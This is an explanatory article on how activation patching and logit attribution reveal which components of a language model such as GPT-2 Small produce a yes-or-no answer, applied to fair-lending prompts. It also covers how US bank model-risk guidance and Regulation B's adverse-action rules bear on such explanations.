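# Activation patching and logit attribution as explanations of regulated decisions by language models

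## Inside a language model: components, the residual stream and logits

Logit attribution and activation patching are techniques for finding which internal parts of a language model produced a particular output. Both come from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to work out the procedure a trained neural network follows. Much of the early work dealt with small grammatical puzzles, but some researchers have since tried the techniques on lending, hiring and medicine, where law or professional rules may require someone to account for a decision.

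*Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan, 2024), by three researchers at the US card issuer and lender Discover Financial Services, applies activation patching and logit attribution to fair lending. US fair lending law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race, age and similar traits. One test prompt describes two loan applicants with the same income. The man has a credit score of 600 and qualified for a loan of 80,000 dollars, while the woman has a score of 800 and qualified for 40,000. The prompt ends by asking whether this is a gender-based fair lending violation, and the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No" as the next word. This is a compliance question rather than a real loan decision, but a model that approved or refused credit in one word would go through the same steps.

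Golgoon and colleagues chose GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, for its simplicity. It has 12 layers and is much smaller than anything a bank would deploy today. The choice also reflects a practical limit, because the techniques need access to a model's internals. BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on financial data, would have been closer to the subject, but its parameters (the numbers set during training) are not public.

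### From words to vectors

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The loan prompt has 61 token positions, with "She" at position 29 and "gender" at position 54. The last position matters most here because the model predicts the next token from it.

GPT-2 is a transformer, the standard design for large language models. *Transformers*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), describes how such a model turns tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each token has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix, and in GPT-2 Small that row is a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position, and the sum is the embedding for that position.

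At this stage the vector at the last position encodes a question mark and its place in the sequence. It contains no information about a woman, a credit score or a loan.

### Attention heads and MLP layers

Each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers has 12 attention heads followed by one MLP layer. The model's components are these heads, the MLP layers and the embedding.

An attention head moves information between positions. To compute its output at the last position, the head multiplies the vector there by a learned matrix, which gives a query. It multiplies the vectors at that position and at every earlier one by two further matrices, which gives each position a key and a value. Next comes a dot product of the query with each key: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The head divides these scores by the square root of the key's length and passes them through a softmax, a function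 that turns any list of scores into positive weights adding up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by a fourth matrix that restores it to full width. For the last position $n$,

$$a_n = \Big(\sum_{j \le n} A_{nj}\, v_j\Big) W_O, \qquad A_{nj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_n \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and $W_O$ is the fourth matrix.

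*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this formula combines two separable operations. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. In the loan prompt, a head could put most of its weight on "She" and so add some information that the applicant is a woman to the last position. GPT-2 Small divides its 768 dimensions equally among the heads of a layer, so each head's value vector has only 64 numbers, which limits how much the head can copy.

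An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which many textbooks call a feedforward layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, typically producing a vector four times as long, then applies a nonlinear function to each number and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Since an MLP layer takes no input from other positions, any information about "She" or "800" that affects the final answer must have reached the last position through attention heads.

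Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 10.2 is the third head of the eleventh layer and 11.11 is the last of the model's 144 heads. Golgoon and colleagues followed the methods of *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), and both studies use this notation. *Interpretability in the Wild* examined how GPT-2 Small finds the next word in sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a drink to". The right answer there is "Mary".

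### The residual stream

Each component adds its output to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel because the stream does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it.

At the last position of the loan prompt, the stream starts as the embedding of the question mark. The 12 heads of layer 0 add their outputs. The MLP layer of layer 0 takes the new total as its input and adds its own output, then the heads of layer 1 do the same, and so on up to layer 11. The final stream is

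$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{l=0}^{11}\sum_{h=0}^{11} a^{\,l.h} + \sum_{l=0}^{11} m^{\,l}$$

where $a^{\,l.h}$ is the output of head $l.h$ at the last position and $m^{\,l}$ is the output of the MLP layer in layer $l$. That makes 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the same sum for transformers in general. Like theirs, the formula here omits bias terms. In GPT-2 each attention layer also adds a constant vector, which is the same for every prompt and belongs to no head in particular.

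With the constants put back, the equality is exact. It lists what each component added but shows little about how those contributions depend on one another. Head 10.2 computes its output from a stream that already includes everything from layers 0 to 9, so a small change in an early layer can alter many later contributions. Contributions can also cancel. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove information from earlier layers by adding its negative.

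### From the final stream to "Yes" or "No"

Before the final stream yields any scores it goes through a normalisation layer, which brings the vector to a standard scale. (The same kind of step comes before every attention layer and every MLP layer.) GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which Ba and colleagues proposed in *Layer Normalization* (2016). It takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the vector's own entries and computes

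$$\operatorname{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors that training sets, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Some later models, Llama 2 among them, use RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean did little good, and they kept only a division by the root mean square of the $d$ entries:

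$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}}$$

with $g$ in the role of $\gamma$. In their experiments the simpler formula performed about as well and cut running time by between 7 and 64 per cent, depending on the model.

The last matrix is the unembedding, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised stream with the "Yes" column is the logit of "Yes", and the "No" column gives the logit of "No" in the same way. A softmax over the whole vocabulary then turns the logits into probabilities.

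Both logits come from the same vector, so one dot product is enough to get the logit difference:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No}) = \operatorname{Norm}(x_{\text{final}}) \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

where $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the two columns. Their difference is a fixed direction in the 768-dimensional space. Once training ends it is the same for every loan prompt, and only the stream varies. Ferrando and colleagues go one step further and write each logit as a sum with one term per component, but their formula omits the final normalisation layer, which matters to anyone who wants to divide a score exactly.

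As an example with invented numbers, suppose the stream has four entries and its final value is (4, 2, 0, −2). The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so LayerNorm, with every entry of $\gamma$ set to 1 and every entry of $\beta$ set to 0, gives (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). If the "Yes" column minus the "No" column is (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0), the logit difference is 0.67 + 0.09 + 0.04, or about 0.8.

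To interpret such a number, raise $e$ to its power. The softmax has the property that

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = e^{\,\text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No})}$$

so a difference of 0.8 makes "Yes" about 2.2 times as likely as "No". The real figures can be just as modest. On a separate set of fair-lending prompts, including one from a customer whose request for a payment plan the lender had refused because of unemployment, Golgoon and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 0.81 and an average probability ratio of 2.26. At that ratio, software that picks the next token at random according to the probabilities would produce "No" in roughly three of every ten yes-or-no answers. Software that always takes the likelier of the two would produce "Yes" every time. The logits are identical in both cases, and the rule for picking a token lies outside everything described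 so far.

The logit difference also excludes the rest of the vocabulary. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Yet the correct name's average probability was only 49 per cent, because other words had most of the remaining probability. Excluding those words is mostly an advantage when studying a choice between two answers. A component that raises the logits of "Yes" and "No" equally, perhaps because the prompt ends in a question, doesn't change the difference, so the difference reflects only the choice between them.

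An auditor with full access to the model could record all 157 vectors behind a single "Yes" and check the arithmetic to the last digit. But a bank examiner wants to know whether the applicant's sex affected the answer, and this is hard to tell from the vectors. The record for head 10.2, for example, is a list of 768 unlabelled numbers. Logit attribution tries to narrow down which components matter by dividing the final score among them. Activation patching also tries to do this, by replacing a component's activity with its activity on another prompt and measuring what changes.

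The auditor also could not recover the mechanism from the model's answers alone. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small networks with identical input–output behaviour but different internal workings. They also examined ten training runs of one language model and found that networks of comparable accuracy used one attention head, two, or at least three for the same task. A lender that retrained its model might therefore see its accuracy hold steady even though different components now produced the answers. The auditor still does not know which parts of this computation produced this "Yes", or what knowing them would establish about the decision.

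## How logit attribution and activation patching work

Logit attribution needs only one run of the model, while activation patching needs a second prompt and at least three runs.

### Dividing the logit difference

The derivation is simplest for a model with RMSNorm. Let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be the vectors that the components write at the last position, and let $s$ be the root mean square of their sum. The logit difference is

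$$\Delta = \frac{g \odot (c_1 + \dots + c_K)}{s} \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

The obstacle to splitting this up is $s$, which depends on all the components together. Logit attribution treats it as a constant. The software records the value of $s$ during the run and divides every component's vector by that same number. Everything else in the formula is linear, so each component gets its own term,

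$$\Delta_i = \frac{(g \odot c_i) \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})}{s}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i = \Delta$$

and the shares add up exactly to the logit difference.

For LayerNorm, we also subtract the mean of each component's entries from its vector, then use the recorded $\sigma$ in place of $s$ and $\gamma$ in place of $g$. The vector $\beta$ adds a fixed amount that is not part of any component's share, and the constant vectors in GPT-2's attention layers have their own shares.

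In an invented model with one head and one MLP layer, the stream has two entries and every entry of $g$ is 1. Subtracting the "No" column from the "Yes" column gives (1, −1). The final stream is (7, 1), so the scale is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$.

| Component | Vector written | Dot product with (1, −1) | Share (divided by 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head | (5, 1) | 4 | 0.8 |
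| MLP layer | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Final stream | (7, 1) | 6 | 1.2 |

A logit difference of 1.2 makes "Yes" about 3.3 times as likely as "No". Exponentials turn sums into products, so the head's share multiplied the odds by about 2.2 and the MLP layer's share by about 1.5. The embedding's share is zero because it added the same amount to both entries, but it still matters because the head and the MLP layer both computed their outputs from it. The split holds only while the scale stays at 5, and deleting any of the three components would change the scale.

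A head's share can be split further by position, because the head's output is a weighted sum over positions. For the loan prompt, software could calculate how much of a head's share came from the position of "She" and how much from the position of "800". By the middle layers, though, the vector at "She" also contains information that earlier heads moved there, so the share from that position can't be attributed to the word alone.

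The logit lens is similar to logit attribution but uses running totals. After the head adds its output, the stream in the example is (6, 2). The logit lens treats this as the final stream and divides it by its own scale, about 4.47, which gives a logit difference of 0.89. Repeating this after each layer shows how far the computation has moved towards "Yes" by that point.

Shares can be misread even when the arithmetic is exact. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, asked two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to fill the gap in sentences like "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" with "able" or "unable". They took the dot product of each attention layer's output with the direction between the two answers, leaving out the normalisation. In the Llama model, layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to favour "unable" whichever answer was right, while layers 6, 7, 15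 and 22 mostly favoured "able". A large share for "Yes" in a lending model could likewise reflect a standing preference for that word, unrelated to the applicant. To check, an auditor would have to compare shares across prompts with opposite correct answers.

### Swapping one activation for another

A component's share in logit attribution does not show which part of the prompt that share depended on. A head with a share of 0.8 might be responding to the applicant's sex, to a credit score or to the question at the end. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, distinguishes techniques that read a model's internal state, such as the logit lens, from those that intervene on it, such as activation patching.

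Activation patching requires two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. In the loan prompt, the man has the lower credit score and the larger loan. A corrupted version could swap the scores, giving the man 800 and the woman 600. His higher score would then explain his larger loan, so the answer should change from "Yes" to "No". Both prompts need the same number of tokens, so that position 29 is "She" in each.

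Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, give the model the clean prompt and save the output of every component at every position.
2. In the corrupted run, give it the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. In the patched run, give it the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved clean version. Let all later layers compute as usual, and record the new logit difference.

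The clean run also supplies a logit difference, and the three together give the fraction of the gap that the patch closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +2.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises the corrupted run's logit difference to +0.5. The patch closes 1.5 of the 3.0 gap, so recovery is 50 per cent. A patch that has no effect scores zero. Scores can also be below zero or above 100 per cent, because some components work against the model's answer.

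This direction, from clean into corrupted, is denoising. Noising reverses it: the software saves the corrupted run's activations and writes one of them into the clean run. The fraction lost is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If noising the same head lowers the clean run from +2.0 to +1.4, the loss is 0.6 out of 3.0, or 20 per cent. In this example, denoising changes the more likely answer from "No" to "Yes", while noising leaves it at "Yes". An auditor who saw only the noising result could conclude that the head made no difference to the decision.

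Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two scores need not agree, because the rest of the network is in its corrupted state during denoising and its clean state during noising. For example, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, patched an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to find what makes it attach a citation to an answer. Noising one head removed more than 60 per cent of the citation behaviour, but denoising a single head typically restored only 10 to 30 per cent.

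Ablation removes everything a component contributes, while patching changes only the part of its activation that differs between the two prompts. In the loan example, both prompts ask about gender and fair lending, so a component that responds only to that topic would score about zero, no matter how much the answer depended on that component.

### Choosing what to patch

The loan prompt has 61 positions, and GPT-2 Small has a combined 156 heads and MLP layers. Testing each one at each position takes 9,516 patched runs for a single pair of prompts, and researchers normally average over many pairs. They can skip positions before the first difference between the prompts, because the activations there are identical in both runs. Attribution patching reduces the computation by estimating all the effects from gradients.

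Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces of the model and moving to smaller ones. The largest useful piece is the whole residual stream at one layer and one position. Patching every position of a layer at once would be pointless, because all later layers would receive clean inputs and recovery would always be 100 per cent. Patching one position at a time shows where the information that decides the answer is at each layer. In Bhattacharyya and Wein's sentences, the two versions could differ only in whether they used "so" or "yet". Patching attention outputs at that word affected the answer in early to middle layers. At the last position, patching a layer's full output left the answer fairly stable in the earlier layers and then flipped it around layer 15 of 32, by which point the model had moved the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

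A researcher can next patch the output of a single attention layer, MLP layer or head to see what that component added at that point. It is also possible to patch just one of a head's three inputs. A query or key patch changes where the head reads from, while a value patch changes only what it copies. If a value patch at the woman's credit score restored most of the "Yes", the head would depend on information stored there. If a query patch did so, the researcher would next look for the earlier component that redirected the head.

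### Direct effects, total effects and path patching

A patched component can affect the answer directly, through what it writes into the final stream, and indirectly, by changing the input to later components. Ordinary activation patching measures the combined effect.

The two-entry model shows the difference. Suppose the head writes (1, 5) instead of (5, 1) on a corrupted prompt, and a researcher patches this vector into the clean run. With the scale held at 5, the head's share changes from 0.8 to −0.8. If the MLP layer still wrote (1, −1), the logit difference would fall from 1.2 to −0.4, a direct effect of 1.6. But the MLP layer takes the head's output as part of its input. Suppose it now writes (−1, 1), with a share of −0.4. The final stream becomes (1, 7), its scale is again 5, and the logit difference is −1.2. The total effect is 2.4, of which 0.8 comes through the MLP layer.

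Logit attribution counts only a head's direct effect on the logits, so an early head can have a tiny share but a large patching effect. A head's output at "She" has no share in the final logits because it can reach the last position only through later heads.

Ordinary activation patching cannot tell some structures apart. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that give the same result. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A acts on the output directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal. To tell them apart, a researcher has to patch a connection between two components instead of a whole component.

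Wang and colleagues designed path patching for this purpose. The researcher picks a sender, which is one head, and a receiver, which is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final stream. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the contrasting one, and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head fixed at its saved output, except the sender, which gets its output from the contrasting prompt. Let the MLP and normalisation layers recompute, and save the input that now reaches the receiver.
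3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver's input replaced by the saved one. Let everything after it compute freely, and compare the logit difference with the original.

Fixing the other heads blocks every route that passes through any of them. The MLP layers are not fixed, so a "direct" effect in this sense can include changes that pass through them. In the two-entry model, path patching from the head to the final stream would give 2.4, because the only indirect route runs through an MLP layer. Comparisons between path-patching results and logit attributions need to account for this. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later developed the method into a general way of stating and testing claims about which routes through a network matter.

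### Where the techniques came from

The basic intervention comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may affect recovery partly by causing headaches that lead patients to take aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a model's neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" 3.1 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it had with "man", which is activation patching under another name.

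In other experiments, Vig and colleagues used sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two workers, and intervened on the attention weights. Changing 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them. This is an encouraging precedent for a fair-lending examiner, though the outcome was a stereotyped continuation of a sentence rather than a decision on an application. The terminology can mislead because Vig and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the part of the effect that passes through the chosen component, which later researchers call that component's total effect.

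*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used the same swap, called an interchange intervention, to test what an activation represents. For example, a researcher might hypothesize that a network that adds three numbers stores the sum of the first two at one location. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This test is stricter than checking whether the output changes, because the researcher has to predict the new output, and the prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extended the approach into a general theory of when a simple causal model describes a network.

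Logit attribution builds on Elhage and colleagues' additive account of transformers. For a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, they expanded the computation into a sum of paths, one directly from the embedding to the logits and one through each head. They left out layer normalisation because it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". This scaling is the $s$ that logit attribution holds fixed.

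In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the researchers created the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Space Needle", rather than by using a second prompt. They then restored one clean activation at a time to see whether the model could still produce "Seattle", a method they called causal tracing. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise cut the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the effect of MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

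### A full example: finding the indirect object

Wang and colleagues combined these methods to explain how GPT-2 Small chooses "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their 15 sentence templates drew on 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy, 79.7 per cent, for the same model on this task. The contrasting prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no right answer.

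The model can do the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. To see how it does this, the researchers worked backwards from the logits. Path patching to the final residual stream identified three heads that strongly pushed the output towards the right name and two that pushed it away. The researchers then looked for heads that altered the queries of the first three, then for heads that altered the values of those heads, and so on back to the first layer. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven roles.

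| Role | Heads | Behaviour in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last position, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
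| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues based the role names on separate experiments as well as on patching. To check that the name movers copy whatever they attend to, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

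They also separated two signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads, one for which name appears twice and one for where it first appears. Patching in outputs with both signals reversed changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal. This is some of the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers could predict how the answer would change.

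The negative name movers are harder to explain. They have the same attention pattern as the name movers but write in the opposite direction, and Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model hedge against confident mistakes. A head's role may also differ between tasks. In Golgoon and colleagues' fair-lending task, head 10.7 was among those that favoured the answer and head 9.6 among those that opposed it, the reverse of their roles here.

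Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads changed their output to compensate. Even head 10.7 switched to favouring the right name. From the heads with no other role in the circuit, they added the eight with the largest effect after the ablation. Only four of these closely resemble name movers, and one, 11.2, pays more attention to the wrong name. They suggested that the compensation was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

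They then tested the circuit in three ways. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit's heads work normally and every other head gives its average output on the three-name sentences, and $F(M)$ is the average logit difference for the full model.

Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's score, $F(C)$, is to the full model's, $F(M)$. The circuit scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87 per cent of the performance. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, differed from the full model by only 0.1. Leaving out heads that oppose the answer raises the score, so an incomplete circuit can look more faithful than a fuller one.

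Completeness is a harder test. For any set of heads $K$ within the circuit, removing $K$ should have about the same effect on the circuit as on the full model:

$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$$

This held when the researchers removed heads at random or one role at a time. When they searched for sets of heads that would make the two diverge, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several roles and revealed little about what the circuit lacked.

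The minimality test requires each head to affect the logit difference in at least one setting where some set of other heads has already been removed. All 26 heads passed, though the smallest effects were around 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

The researchers left the MLP layers running in all these tests, so none of the tests covers them. With every MLP layer after the first ablated, the logit difference dropped to −1.1 and the model could no longer do the task. So the circuit describes how information about names moves between positions, but leaves out other processing needed to produce the answer.

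Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. They acknowledged that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.

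## What banking, credit and AI rules ask of an explanation

Wang and colleagues could choose their own tests of a good explanation, but lenders must meet standards set by legislators, regulators and courts. US credit law and the European Union's AI Act both require companies to explain certain things to certain people, but neither mentions attention heads or circuits. US bank regulators also publish more technical guidance on models, but it does not bind banks.

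### US guidance on bank models

For fifteen years the main reference for US banks was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on managing the risks of relying on models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

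SR 26-2 mentions interpretability once, in a passage on conceptual soundness, the part of validation that assesses a model's design and assumptions. The agencies say that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important in some cases, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. They don't define interpretability measures, so the phrase could cover activation patching or, equally, a ranking of input variables. A bank could also choose benchmarking instead.

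The rest of the guidance deals at least as much with results. In outcomes analysis, a bank compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as which borrowers defaulted. The agencies also describe "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. These experts could use component attributions as one source of evidence, but the guidance does not require it.

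When a bank buys a model, the vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge this, but they still describe it as sound practice to understand the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. They don't say how a bank should do this without access to the model's internals. A bank without that access can't use activation patching or logit attribution unless the vendor runs them or gives the bank access.

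The guidance is not enforceable. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but under a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing text) because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. The exclusion covers most of the models that interpretability researchers study. The sentence on interpretability measures applies to a conventional machine learning model that scores loan applications, but not to a chatbot that answers questions about fair lending. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a language model adapted to produce only an approve-or-refuse score, since it does not define "generative". For anything outside the guidance's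 scope, the agencies refer banks to their own risk management and governance practices.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, supports removing a framework that suited language models poorly but objects that the agencies did not replace it. Its author expects examiners to ask banks about testing and effective challenge for generative AI even without a replacement. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although regulators had issued it as guidance.

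Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI, including its use in lending, in every routine examination. The agencies were treating these conversations mainly as fact-finding and had not mandated specific practices. State regulators supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that their umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use.

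In April the three agencies also said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative AI. It is unclear whether they had done so by early December 2026.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for examiners that covers generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term does not imply that a system surpasses human experts. According to a footnote, the agency prepared the framework with AI's help, and a human reviewed and approved it.

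The OCC's supervisory framework explicitly covers credit decisions, but it sets no expectations for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may use it to decide what to look at and how closely.

Under this approach, a system's consequences matter more than its technical complexity. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a small language model that refuses loans could deserve closer examination than a much larger one that summarises meetings.

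Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework's components. Some established model risk principles for development, validation and monitoring may be instructive. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the possible consequences, how fast the model changes, its non-determinism (the same prompt can produce different answers) and any reliance on vendors or continuously updated models. The appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is.

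The framework lists documentation and auditability under "assurance", together with testing, vendor risk and internal audit. The OCC defines assurance as evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. A bank could provide such evidence by recording who approved a model's use, what the model may do and how the bank tested it, without explaining how the network computed a particular answer.

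According to Morrison Foerster, explainability is also one of the factors that may affect a use's risk rating, alongside reversibility, customer impact and autonomy. The compliance component also says that a system's opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the rules. But using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, so a bank that refuses credit still owes the applicant whatever credit law requires.

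### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply to banks and other creditors whatever technology they use. A creditor that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice. For consumer credit, the notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Citing internal policies or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

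The *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), from the research organisation FinRegLab, applies the same standard to machine learning models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, notices must "specifically and accurately explain the principal reasons" for a denial or a higher rate. FinRegLab adds that lenders should validate the reliability of an explanation technique in the context where they use it.

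Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a creditor that uses a credit scoring system must give reasons that relate only to factors the system actually scored. The creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it puzzling, such as the age of a car. The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

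Creditors may choose among methods for finding the principal reasons. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant received 10 points for length of employment and 30 for income, while the comparison group averaged 25 and 35. The shortfalls are 15 and 5, so length of employment comes first on the notice.

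This method depends on a scorecard that awards points for each factor, but a language model that reads an application as text has no scorecard. The model may not count as a credit scoring system, because Regulation B reserves that term for systems that meet statistical requirements and treats every other method as judgmental. For judgmental systems, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to facts in the applicant's record that the person making the decision reviewed. For both kinds of system, a reason is a fact about the applicant, such as income or payment history. Whether a finding about an attention head could be turned into such a reason is a separate problem.

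The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, took the position in Circular 2022-03 that a creditor cannot use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, which also addressed complex models, it said that a creditor may not tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample checklist of common reasons if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

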